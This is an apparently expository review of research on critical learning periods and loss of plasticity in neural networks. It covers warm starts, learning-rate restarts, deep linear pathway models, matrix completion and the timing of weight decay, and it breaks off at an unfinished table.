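**Loss of plasticity** has the name most similar to information plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of two-class tasks made from pairs of ImageNet categories, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The networks labelled up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did only slightly better than a linear model, or worse. Their accuracy fell this way at every learning rate the researchers tried.

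In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time and kept training on the old ones, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its units had become almost inactive, and the outputs of the rest had become less varied. Penalising large weights reduced the loss of plasticity in many cases, and continually reinitialising a few little-used units removed it in this experiment. Other researchers have since also seen loss of plasticity in transformers, according to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026).

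These experiments measure how well a network learns its next task, not how information moves between layers. The decline also builds up over many tasks, whereas a single period of about 40 epochs on blurred images can damage All-CNN. A network could lose plasticity in this sense because half its units have died, even if each layer's share of the information stayed the same.

"Unable to learn" has several meanings. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, distinguish a network that cannot reduce its training loss on new data, one that can do so only slowly, and one that fits the new data perfectly but generalises worse than a fresh network. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still use both training loss and generalisation to define loss of plasticity. This distinction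 may explain why *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the problem is less severe when tasks change gradually, while Berariu and colleagues found that changing the data gradually did not remove the gap in generalisation.

### Warm starts

The gap they studied comes from a simple experiment. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of a dataset until it converged and then continued with all of it. They compared its accuracy on held-out images with that of a network trained on all the data from random weights. Both kinds of network fitted their training data. With the Adam optimiser, the accuracies were:

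| Data | Network | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The accuracies are low partly because Ash and Adams used no data augmentation and a small constant learning rate. Logistic regression loses little accuracy, as expected, because its loss is convex. The gap in the deeper networks is surprising because both halves of the data come from the same source, so the only problem with the early images is that there are too few of them.

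Berariu and colleagues found that five to ten epochs of Adam on the first half of the data were enough to cause the performance gap, before the network had fully fitted that half. The gap grew when they added data in more stages, and it persisted in deeper and wider ResNets.

Pretraining can still be useful. Ash and Adams also trained a network on one dataset and then moved it to another. Pretraining often helped when the second dataset was small, but once that dataset was large enough, starting from random weights frequently worked better.

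Warm starts and early blur both leave a network worse off than a fresh one, but they may damage different parts of it. When Berariu and colleagues reset parts of a warm-started ResNet-18 to random weights, they had to reset the last four or five of its six parts to recover full accuracy. Keeping the first one or two did not speed up training. Resetting parts of blur-damaged networks in the same way would test whether overdeveloped top layers hinder the middle ones.

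### Restarting the learning rate

Pawlak's replication is the most direct challenge to the claim that the damage is permanent. In his ResNet-18 experiments, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% each epoch. A network trained on blurred images until epoch 100 therefore starts training on clean images at a rate of about 0.005. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 when the blurring ended, the gap in accuracy almost closed.

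He then treated a warm start as another kind of deficit, training the network for the first epochs on only 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set. This did more damage than the blur, and longer pretraining made it worse, but resetting the learning rate reversed the damage completely. The size of the damage is therefore a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. The images in the small set were sharp, so the network may have had less to rebuild in its early layers.

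The higher the new learning rate, the more accuracy the network recovered. Resetting the rate to 0.001 after a deficit of 20 or 40 epochs made accuracy worse, because the ordinary schedule would still have been at about 0.054 or 0.030, respectively. Changing the rate is therefore not enough by itself, because the network needs large steps to recover.

The constant-rate test in the 2019 paper does not answer this objection, because Achille and colleagues set the learning rate at only 0.001, which let the network converge without much overfitting. Over 160 clean epochs, the rates add up to 0.16, compared with about 1.65 in the ordinary control run, which starts at 0.05. By this rough gauge, the constant rate lets the weights change about as little during clean training as the ordinary schedule does when the blur ends around epoch 77.

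The test still shows that training on blurred images puts a network in a state that is harder to leave, because at the same low learning rate it ends up less accurate than a network that starts from random weights. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) attributes critical periods mainly to depth and the structure of the data rather than to details of optimisation. Both accounts can be right if depth and data determine how hard the weights are to change, and the learning rate determines whether training changes them anyway.

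When Pawlak reset the learning rate after training a network on blurred images, a small gap remained between it and his reference network. Part of the gap may arise because the reference network trained on clean images for the same total number of epochs, and so saw more of them. Pawlak also writes that a higher learning rate helps less when the deficit affects only some classes. However, his confusion matrices compare networks trained with and without the deficit, and do not show how resetting the rate affects these errors.

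Raj, Gandhi and colleagues dispute the word "irreversible" on different grounds. They point out that blurring images early in training makes networks more robust, but concede that the critical-period hypothesis holds for accuracy on clean images.

In biologists' terms, Pawlak's result suggests the period is sensitive rather than critical, at least for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It is weaker evidence about information plasticity itself, because he measured accuracy, not Fisher information. Repeating the layer-by-layer measurements after a restart would show whether the middle layers recover their normal share.

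### Recovery by overwriting

Giving a damaged network new random weights would remove the damage, along with everything else it had learned. Recovery after a restart could work in a similar way, by erasing some of what the network had learned.

Evidence from warm starts suggests that the loss of plasticity is not always permanent. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in both rounds of training. Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of fresh ones, but took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from, and across all settings, accuracy tended to be lower when this correlation was higher. Ash and Adams conclude that the successful networks had "forgotten" the first round. Berariu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the learning rate for the second round closed much of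 the gap between pretrained and fresh networks. They suggest that a pretrained network is already insensitive to many irrelevant details of the images, so its gradients contain less noise. On this account, training explores less and settles in a narrower minimum unless larger steps compensate for the reduced noise.

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tried to overwrite old features. They trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then raised the learning rate again and trained on the full dataset for another 70. They measured changes in the features by tracking which units were active for each image and how similar the network's responses to different images were. When the size of the weights was held roughly constant, raising the learning rate changed the features substantially, and final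 accuracy no longer depended on how much data the network had started with.

When Lyle and colleagues let the weights grow, the second round changed the features less, even though the updates were about as large. A step of a given size has less effect on larger weights. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value may therefore not restore the original conditions, which could be another reason some damage survives a restart.

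The same treatment, a higher learning rate, also worked on small transformers learning modular addition. It triggered grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training set, even when the networks had already trained for several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low to produce the jump. Long training alone had therefore not removed their ability to form new features.

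A network can recover without losing everything it has learned. Ash and Adams's "shrink and perturb" method multiplies all the weights by a number λ below 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. When data arrived 1,000 images at a time, a ResNet with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch and took much less time to train. Shrinking the weights this much barely changes a ResNet's predictions, so most of what it has learned survives.

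The method makes the network less certain. In a plain network of *L* layers, without batch normalisation or constant offsets, multiplying the weights by λ multiplies the final scores by λ^*L*. With nine layers and λ = 0.6, the scores shrink about a hundredfold. The class with the highest score stays the same, but the probabilities become nearly equal and the loss on familiar images rises. Ash and Adams think this helps because old and new images then produce gradients of similar size, whereas the gradients from new images dominated before. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports even better accuracy after a warm start with a different weight-rescaling method.

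For blur, it is still an open question whether recovery involves restoring or overwriting. One could test this by correlating the weights before and after a restart, or by training the recovered network on blurred images again to see whether it relearns them faster than a fresh network. Plantinga and colleagues used the second approach to find traces of a lost language in speech models.

### Damage at a constant rate

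Experiments from 2026 show that early data can do lasting harm even when the learning rate does not fall. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) compare a network that starts on other data with one that starts on the target data. Both then receive the same long training on mostly target data, and the difference in their final loss is called primacy sensitivity. Unlike information plasticity, primacy sensitivity is a single number, but it measures performance rather than the network's inner organisation.

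The experiment used fully connected networks with two hidden layers and three sets of small images, including MNIST. One group of networks spent its first 30,000 steps on images with random labels, and the other spent them on the real task. Both groups then trained for 120,000 steps at a constant learning rate with nothing reset. Narrow networks that began with random labels stayed clearly less accurate than those that began with the real task. In wide networks, the difference almost disappeared.

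Their explanation resembles information plasticity, but within layers. In narrow networks, many of the units that responded most strongly to the random-label data were also among the most active on the real task at the end of training. Wide networks used more separate sets of units for the two, so they did not have to convert the old units as narrow networks did. Berariu and colleagues still found a warm-start gap in wide ResNets, so spare width does not help in every setting.

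Two features of the design weaken the comparison with a temporary deficit. Every fourth step of the second phase still used random labels, so the bad data was never completely removed. The group that started on the real task also trained on it for 120,000 steps in total, against 90,000 for the other group. Harwani and Zheng trained until accuracy had settled, which reduces the second problem, but a fresh network given only the second phase would be a cleaner control. They also did not test whether a higher rate would undo the damage. Their remedy is to mix some of the later data into training from the start, which they report works in language models of up to a billion parameters.

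*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with only two hidden units can get stuck for a very long time. Each unit is active for half of all possible inputs. The first task pulls the units towards the same direction, and weight decay shrinks the angle δ between them exponentially. The second task requires them to separate, but only inputs that activate exactly one unit push them apart, and these make up a fraction δ/π of the total. On all other inputs, the update tends to draw the units closer together.

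If every training step averaged over all possible inputs, the rare useful ones would always push the units slightly apart, and the units would separate after a delay proportional to the length of the first task. Real training uses small batches, which may contain none of these inputs. With 16 inputs per batch, a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.05, once the angle is below about 0.00001 radians, the expected number of useful inputs before the units effectively merge is less than one. Zhao and colleagues show that the network then stays stuck, with high probability, for a time that grows exponentially as the learning rate gets smaller.

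This is a clear case of a training procedure failing to use plasticity that exists in principle, but it probably does not explain Pawlak's recoveries. In this model, the expected number of useful inputs is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so a moderately higher rate makes recovery through such inputs less likely. Larger batches would help more.

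## Critical periods in deep linear networks

Many factors might make early damage to a convolutional network last, including units that stop responding, normalisation and a falling learning rate. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (ICLR 2024), Kleinman, Achille and Soatto removed all of these and still found that early deficits had lasting effects.

A deep linear network has no nonlinear units, so its layers' matrices multiply into a single matrix and the network can compute only what one layer could. Its learning is more complicated than a single layer's. If the output is *w*₂*w*₁*x*, the gradient for each weight depends on the other weight, so learning is slow while both are small and then speeds up. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives formulas for this process, including the long plateaus and sudden drops in error that nonlinear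 networks also show. Researchers can use such formulas to calculate how a deficit affects each thing the network learns, instead of inferring it from a summary such as the Fisher trace.

### A race between two pathways

The two-pathway model comes from earlier work on brains with parallel visual streams. In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (2022), Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice fed the same input into two separate stacks of linear layers and added their outputs. Their task had eight items and fifteen properties, arranged in a hierarchy. All the items share one property, each half shares another, each pair shares a third, and each item has one of its own.

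Singular value decomposition splits a task like this into independent features, each with a strength *S*. All eight items here share the strongest feature. The next strongest separates the two halves, and the four weakest distinguish the two members of each pair. The network has learned a feature when the pathways' contributions *k*ₐ and *k*_b add up to *S*, and any split between them gives the same output.

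In a balanced network, all *D* layers of a pathway give a feature the same weight *w*, so the pathway's strength is *k* = *w*^*D*. For infinitely small steps of gradient descent on the squared error, each weight grows at the rate *w*^(*D*−1)(*S* − *k*ₐ − *k*_b). The chain rule then gives one equation per pathway for each feature:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = D\,k^{2-2/D}\,(S - k_a - k_b)$$

Kleinman and colleagues use a slightly more general pair of equations, in which the last layer's weight can differ from the others. The bracketed term is the remaining error, which both pathways share, so both stop learning when it reaches zero. The power of *k* makes a strong pathway grow faster than a weak one, and this advantage is larger in deeper networks.

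The following example shows how much depth matters, using numbers that do not come from any of the papers. Pathway A starts at 0.02, pathway B starts at 0.01, and the feature has strength 10.

| Depth | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Dividing A's equation by B's cancels the error and leaves a quantity that stays constant during training. At depth 1 it is the difference between the strengths, which soon becomes negligible. At depth 2 it is their ratio, so A stays twice as strong as B. At greater depths it is

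$$k_b^{\,2/D-1} - k_a^{\,2/D-1}$$

Shi and colleagues derive the same quantity as an approximation for strong features. At depth 3, this quantity starts at 4.64 − 3.68 = 0.96. The only two strengths that sum to 10 and keep the quantity at 0.96 are 9.66 and 0.34.

A deficit can create the initial lead. Suppose both pathways start at 0.01 in a depth-3 network, and a deficit temporarily stops B from learning. A needs about 0.096 units of time to double to 0.02, which is less than a quarter of the time it would need to learn half the feature on its own. If B starts learning again at that point, it ends up with 0.3 out of 10. A deficit of the same length at depth 2 would give A a bigger lead, because small strengths grow faster there, but B would still end up with 1.3.

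After that, the error is zero, so neither pathway has a gradient and further training on the same data changes nothing. If the feature's strength later rose from 10 to 11, both pathways would start learning again, but B would grow at about 1/85 of A's speed, so A would do nearly all the learning before B grew much.

The paper lists vanishing gradients among the defects that linear networks avoid, but this is only partly true. B falls behind because its gradients are small. They are small because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of all the other layers, which happens in linear networks too.

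### Early, middle and late deficits

Kleinman and colleagues trained a network with two pathways of depth 4 on the family-tree task, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. During a deficit, they froze pathway B's weights for 150 epochs but kept adding its output to pathway A's, so pathway A only had to learn what was still missing.

When the deficit started at epoch 0, A learned every feature and B learned none. When it started at epoch 400, the network had already learned the stronger features in both pathways, and A took over only the four weakest. A deficit starting at epoch 750 had a negligible effect, and both pathways ended up with equal shares. Each feature is therefore vulnerable to the deficit only until the network has learned it. The differential equations closely matched the simulated training, and networks with nonlinear units behaved much the same.

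The experimental design almost guarantees that late deficits are harmless. A frozen pathway cannot learn anything false, and by epoch 750 it had nothing left to learn. Blurring a convolutional network's images is different, because the network keeps learning during the deficit and may overwrite what it learned earlier.

The equal shares also depend on the starting weights, which Kleinman and colleagues made nearly identical for both pathways. With random starting weights, Shi and colleagues found roughly even sharing at depth 2, but lopsided sharing at depths 3 and 4 even without a deficit. By depth 7, the strongest features were concentrated in one pathway or the other, and which one varied from run to run. So in deep networks, one pathway would probably dominate even without an early deficit, and the deficit mostly determines which one.

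Unequal starting weights can matter even in a network with a single hidden layer. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) analyses two pathways of one hidden unit each and finds that imbalances between the weights into and out of a unit can lead to specialisation, so depth is not the only reason one pathway can come to dominate the other.

Another simulation repeated a 1972 animal experiment by R. W. Guillery, who closed one eye of a young animal and destroyed a small patch of the retina in the open one. The closed eye later served only the part of the visual field that the damaged patch would have covered. In the simulation, Kleinman and colleagues froze pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed the second-strongest feature from pathway A. After the freeze, B learned only that feature.

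This result also shows why B normally fails to catch up. B could learn as well after 200 frozen epochs as before, but A had already removed the error on every feature except the missing one, so B had little left to learn from. The model therefore supports competition as a cause of critical periods, and gives less support to the idea that a network loses its ability to learn with age. It also fits the finding that closing both eyes does less harm than closing one, since freezing both pathways at the start would only delay the competition between them.

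The deficits in this model never make the network less accurate, because it learns the same input-output mapping however the pathways divide the features. They do cause a lasting change in the network's internal organisation, but this does not count as a critical period if the term requires lower final performance.

### Filling in a matrix

Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion to study performance on unseen data. The network receives some entries of a large table and has to predict the rest, much as a streaming service predicts a customer's film ratings from the ratings it already has. This is possible if the table has low rank, meaning that it is the sum of a few patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A table of rank 5 is the sum of five such patterns.

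The network's prediction is the product of *D* matrices. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends towards a low-rank product, even though nothing in the loss rewards low rank. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that greater depth strengthens this tendency. The reason resembles the race between pathways. A pattern of strength σ grows at a rate proportional to *D*σ^(2−2/*D*), so strong patterns grow faster and may fit the visible entries before weak ones have grown.

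Kleinman and colleagues used 100-by-100 tables and usually showed the network 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. They trained it on a table of rank 10, then switched to one of rank 5 and trained for another 30,000 epochs. The learning rate stayed at 0.2 throughout. They compared the final error with that of a network trained only on the second table.

Networks of depth 2 and 3 did worse after a long first phase, and the effect was larger at depth 3. At depth 1, the first phase made no difference. That result is not very informative, because a depth-1 network adjusts only the observed entries and leaves the hidden ones near their random starting values. Its error was 0.795 even without a deficit, compared with 0.053 at depth 2 and 0.0001 at depth 3. The depth-3 network also had the most room to get worse, which makes it hard to compare the harm across depths.

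The relation between the tasks mattered as well. At depth 3, starting on a table of rank 2 or rank 5 did no harm. The damage came from patterns that the network had learned for the first table and did not need for the second. With 2,000 visible entries, a first phase of up to 10,000 epochs was safe, because the network had not yet learned many patterns. If the switch came later, the old patterns stayed in the solution and helped to fit the visible entries of the new table, but made the predictions for the hidden ones worse. Smaller starting weights extended the safe period but increased the eventual damage.

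The harm disappeared with 3,000 or 4,000 visible entries, and a rough parameter count suggests why. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank *r* has *r*(200 − *r*) free parameters, so a solution that keeps ten old patterns and adds five new ones has 2,775. That is enough to fit 2,000 entries, so the error can reach zero with the old patterns still in place. It is generally too few to fit 3,000, so some error remains until training removes the old patterns. This estimate leaves out how training finds a solution, but it puts the threshold in the right range.

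In a second kind of deficit, the network was trained at first on only 1,000 entries of the final table and later on all of them, much like a warm start. At depth 3, this did harm when the final number of entries was 1,250 or 1,500, but not when it was much larger. More data can therefore repair the damage without a reset or a change in learning rate, provided that the data contradict what the network learned before.

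### Damage without a fall in Fisher information

Kleinman and colleagues do not measure Fisher information in this paper, but one can calculate it for the race between pathways. With squared error, the natural choice is to treat the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The trace for a single feature is then

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F = D\left(k_a^{\,2-2/D} + k_b^{\,2-2/D}\right)$$

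In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, Kim and Lee (2026) derive the same expression for the curvature of the loss once the network has fitted its data. In the depth-3 example, the trace rises from 0.02 to 62 without ever falling, because both strengths keep growing until the error is gone. Pathway A accounts for 99% of the final trace.

An early deficit can thus permanently set how two pathways divide information, without any pruning phase. The weak pathway never developed the connections it lacks, because the other pathway had already removed the error that would have driven its learning. If Achille and colleagues had trained only networks like this, they would have seen lasting effects of early deficits with no reorganisation phase to explain them.

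The model therefore supports the third claim of the original account, that temporary deficits matter most while Fisher information is rising, but not the second, that the rise is memorisation and the fall is the removal of redundant connections. Support for the third claim is also limited, because it rests on two separate sets of experiments. The pathway simulations moved a deficit of fixed length through training but produced no loss of accuracy. The matrix experiments produced a loss of accuracy, but every deficit began at epoch 0 and only its length varied. Moving a fixed-length deficit through training on matrix completion would test whether its timing affects accuracy.

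Fisher information could still play a part in real image classifiers, which use cross-entropy loss and whose Fisher information traces do fall. The linear model shows only that early deficits can have lasting effects without that fall.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes the critical periods in deep linear networks from the gradual loss of plasticity in networks that train on many tasks. It attributes the critical periods to a manufactured defect in one half of the network, for which the other half compensates. That describes the pathway model well, but not matrix completion, where the network has only one pathway and the problem comes from what it learned earlier.

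### Does depth make the damage worse?

In the later paper *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) dispute the conclusion that depth makes critical periods worse. They trained networks of depth 2 to 5 on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 table and then on 3,000. The warm start harmed the depth-2 networks most. The deeper networks found solutions of fairly low rank even from the smaller set, so they had less to correct when trained on the larger one.

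Shin and Yun note that they trained each phase until the loss fell below a fixed threshold, whereas Kleinman and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs and reported relative errors. Some of the harm Kleinman and colleagues found in deep networks may therefore have come from unfinished training. The amount of data also differed. When Kleinman and colleagues compared depths on a partly hidden table, they eventually revealed only 1,500 entries, and their depth-3 networks suffered much less with more data. The two papers' results may agree for depth-3 networks with 3,000 entries even if their conclusions about the general effect of depth differ.

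Shin and Yun also use a theorem to explain why a depth-2 network can get stuck. In their example, the network learns a two-by-two matrix of ones, which has rank 1, but at first it trains on only the two diagonal entries. If its starting weights are equal on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, it learns the identity matrix, which has rank 2. It then trains on the top-right entry as well. The only rank-1 matrix that fits all three entries has a 1 in the bottom-left corner, but the theorem shows that the network's prediction there stays negative for as long as training continues.

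The network loses plasticity because it fits the new entry too easily. Its weights are already large, so small changes are enough to fit the entry, and the error shrinks exponentially before the network has reorganised what it learned first. A network that starts from small weights has to build its solution from the visible entries together.

Different training rules might remove the leftover patterns. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot study matrix completion with weight decay, where each update uses one randomly chosen entry. They find that training jumps from high-rank to low-rank solutions but not back. Kleinman and colleagues used neither weight decay nor random updates; they minimised only the prediction error, using every visible entry at each step. Such jumps might still be too rare to help in practice. Achille and colleagues trained convolutional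 networks with both random batches and weight decay, and blur still damaged them.

### Larger steps reopen the race

The equations for the two pathways assume infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee show that large steps can reverse the outcome. Gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above depth 2, a solution that puts a feature in one pathway has higher curvature than one that shares it. For two pathways of depth 3 and a feature of strength 10, the curvature is about 65 if one pathway carries the whole feature and 51 if they share it equally. With a learning rate between about 0.031 and 0.039, gradient descent can therefore settle at the equally shared solution but not at the single-pathway one.

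In their simulations, one pathway first became dominant, as usual. Once the curvature passed the limit, the error began to oscillate, which moved strength from the dominant pathway to the weaker one. This transfer stopped when the curvature fell back to the limit, so moderately large steps led to partial sharing and larger ones to nearly equal sharing. If the steps were too large, the dominant pathway could change sign, which ended the rebalancing. Kim and Lee saw the same shift towards sharing in a small network with tanh units, although such networks typically needed slightly higher learning rates.

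This weakens the claim that critical periods depend on depth and data rather than on details of optimisation. It may also explain why Pawlak's networks recovered when he raised the learning rate, although his ResNets used small batches and a different loss. Training in the model depends only on the current strengths, not on how an imbalance arose, so large steps should affect an imbalance created by a deficit just as they affect the slightly unequal starting weights that Kim and Lee used.

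The rebalancing also reverses the original account of how curvature relates to plasticity. Achille and colleagues suggest that the fall in Fisher information prevents a network from redistributing information. In Kim and Lee's networks, curvature falls because the pathways are redistributing what they have learned.

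## How the timing of regularisation and early curvature affect the final network

Early regularisation, like early training on blurred images, can have lasting effects. Regularisation is a general name for additions to training that are meant to improve accuracy on new data. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) used data without deficits and varied when they applied regularisation. They also measured Fisher information, so their results bear on the fifth claim, that a fall in Fisher information helps a network generalise.

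### Regularising early or late

Golatkar and colleagues tested weight decay and data augmentation (random cropping and mirroring of the training images). They trained ResNet-18 and All-CNN on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, usually with a learning rate that fell by 3% per epoch. They kept one method on throughout training while varying the timing of the other.

Stopping either method after about 100 epochs made no measurable difference to final accuracy, but starting weight decay late lowered it. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 mislabelled about 5% of test images with weight decay from the beginning and about 7% when it began at epoch 50. Both networks were minimising the same loss from epoch 50 onwards, so weight decay cannot work only by changing which final solution is best. The weights also kept changing in size after each switch, which counts against the idea that the network was stuck.

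In a third experiment, weight decay was active for only 50 epochs:

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy | Total shrinkage, relative to the first window |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points | 100% |
| 25–75 | 1.39 points | 47% |
| 50–100 | 0.24 points | 22% |

The last column is derived from the learning-rate schedule and does not appear in the paper. At each step, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction proportional to the learning rate, so the same setting shrinks them less as the rate falls. Delaying weight decay by 50 epochs removes almost four fifths of the total shrinkage, while stopping it at epoch 100 removes less than 5%. These experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of weight decay's timing from the effect of its total amount. A schedule that cut the learning rate tenfold every 60 epochs gave similar results but has the same problem. Runs at a constant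 learning rate of 0.001 were inconclusive because the error was almost twice as high as usual.

The effect of data augmentation depended much less on timing. Applying it for 50 epochs had about the same effect at any point in training, although in networks without batch normalisation it mattered most in the middle. The finding of an early critical period for regularisation therefore applies mainly to weight decay.

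In NeurIPS's published reviews (2019) of the paper, one reviewer suggested that late weight decay fails because the weights have already grown large and need more time to shrink, and pointed out that they were still shrinking when training ended. The reviewer also thought CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were too similar to support a general claim. In their reply, Golatkar and colleagues added experiments on images of house numbers and on ImageNet.

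### The effective learning rate

Weight decay also changes how fast a normalised network learns, by shrinking the weights. Halving the weights of a normalised layer doubles their gradient, so a step at the same learning rate is twice as long and changes the weights four times as much relative to their size. The relative change therefore depends on the effective learning rate, η/‖*w*‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of the weights.

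In *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020) argue that this explains the timing results. They repeated the experiment with three networks and datasets. Without weight decay, the weights grew mostly in the first epochs. Weight decay during the first 50 epochs prevented this growth, and the weights stayed small for the rest of training. When weight decay began at epoch 50, the weights took many epochs to shrink.

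The team then trained networks without weight decay but, after every epoch, rescaled their weights to the size of those in a network with early, late or constant weight decay. The learning curves roughly matched those of the networks trained with weight decay. Rescaling a normalised layer changes only how fast it learns afterwards, so the match is good evidence that weight decay works here through the size of the weights. Early weight decay also beat late weight decay in networks without batch normalisation, where the argument about scale is less exact.

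How much the weights grow depends on the data. When Bjorck and colleagues shuffled the labels, the weights moved a long way but hardly grew. Their explanation is that with correct labels, earlier pictures of dogs have already strengthened the weights that recognise dogs, so scaling those weights up also lowers the loss on the next batch. Shuffled labels offer no such shared pattern. On this account, early growth of the weights is a sign of general learning rather than memorisation. (For shuffled CIFAR-10 they used a tenth of the usual learning rate, which may also have slowed the growth.)

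Golatkar and colleagues had considered the explanation based on effective learning rate and accept part of it. In their networks, the average effective rate over the first 100 epochs correlated with final accuracy at 0.96. But a network with weight decay from epoch 50 to 100 had a higher effective rate for most of training than one with weight decay from epoch 0 to 50, and it gained far less accuracy. They conclude that a high effective rate helps only during the critical period. But the average over the last 100 epochs also correlated with accuracy, at 0.85, so the correlations alone do little to single out the early phase.

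### Timing at an equal dose

Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, varied when they applied weight decay while keeping its amount fixed. They trained language models of 162 million to 1.4 billion parameters and applied weight decay for a tenth of training, always while the learning rate was constant, so that for a given model size it shrank the weights by the same factor whenever it was applied. Weight decay at the start of training lowered the final loss at every size, and weight decay that began 60% of the way through raised the loss.

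Timing matters even when the dose is the same, but the very beginning is not always the best time. In one series with the smallest model, a window at the start of training lowered the final loss by 0.018 nats, one starting at 20% of training lowered it by 0.024, and one starting at 60% raised it by 0.006. Most of the comparisons use a single run per setting.

The benefit can take a long time to appear. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, weight decay during the first 44% of training left the loss 0.26 nats higher than in a model without it. The treated model's loss matched the untreated model's only after 73% of training and finished 0.028 nats lower. Its weights were 12–16% of their normal size when weight decay stopped, and only 60–66% at the end of training.

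To find out when the gain from early weight decay arises, Arefin and colleagues recorded the size of each training step relative to the weights, then reused these relative step sizes in small models whose weights they held at a fixed size. Copying the step sizes from a run with early weight decay lowered the final loss by 0.022 nats. When they used normal step sizes during the weight-decay window and the copied ones only afterwards, 0.018 nats of this gain remained. Using the copied step sizes only during the window and then returning to ordinary training lowered the loss by just 0.0003 nats.

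Most of the benefit therefore came from larger steps after weight decay had stopped. This is hard to reconcile with Golatkar and colleagues' view that early regularisation steers a network into a good region, where later choices matter little. It suggests instead that early weight decay works because it leaves the weights small for the rest of training. Larger steps do not always help, though, since late weight decay also enlarges them by shrinking the weights, and it does harm. The effect also depends on the optimiser. These models used Muon, which gives each weight matrix an update of roughly fixed size. With AdamW, a more common choice, early weight decay helped the 162-million-parameter model but not a 405-million-parameter one.

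*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar delay. According to the paper, weight decay speeds up early learning but also adds noise, which hides the benefit until the learning rate falls. The model with weight decay ended up worse than the one without it when this final fall took up 10% of training, but better when the fall was longer.

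Early weight decay also has no effect on some tasks. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small transformers to apply two permutations in a row and tested them on pairs that had not occurred together in training. Accuracy was 15% both without weight decay and with weight decay only in the first quarter of training. It was 93% with the same amount in the second quarter and 91% with the same amount spread over the whole run. Ali argues that weight decay can favour a general solution over a memorised one only after the two have started to diverge.

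This explanation does not account for the effect of starting the first window just 100 steps later, which raised average accuracy from 15% to 61% even though the two windows share 4,900 of their 5,000 steps. Either weight decay is harmful in the first 100 steps, or it is unusually important in the 100 steps added at the end. Ali found no such window in a grokking task, where constant weight decay worked better.

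### Two opposite results on the early Fisher peak

Golatkar and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks that had all fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly. Weight decay raised the early peak of the Fisher trace but hardly changed its final value. The height of the peak had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy, while the final value had a correlation of 0.29, which was not statistically significant.

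Achille and colleagues had seen the reverse with blur, where the damaged networks had the higher trace. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that too much or too little curvature may be harmful.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that, when they varied the learning rate and batch size, the networks with the highest trace in the first few epochs ended up least accurate. They call the steep early rise in the trace at low learning rates a "catastrophic Fisher explosion".

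They then tried to prevent the explosion directly, by adding a Fisher penalty to the loss *L*:

$$L + \alpha\,\Big\|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g(x_i,\hat y_i)\Big\|^2$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss for image *x*ᵢ with a label *ŷ*ᵢ drawn from the network's own predictions, *B* is the number of images in the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty squares the average gradient instead of averaging the squared gradients, as the trace does, but the penalty and the trace rose and fell together during training.

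The table gives test accuracies at the best learning rate, and at a rate 10 to 30 times lower with and without the penalty:

| Network and data | Best rate | Low rate | Low rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
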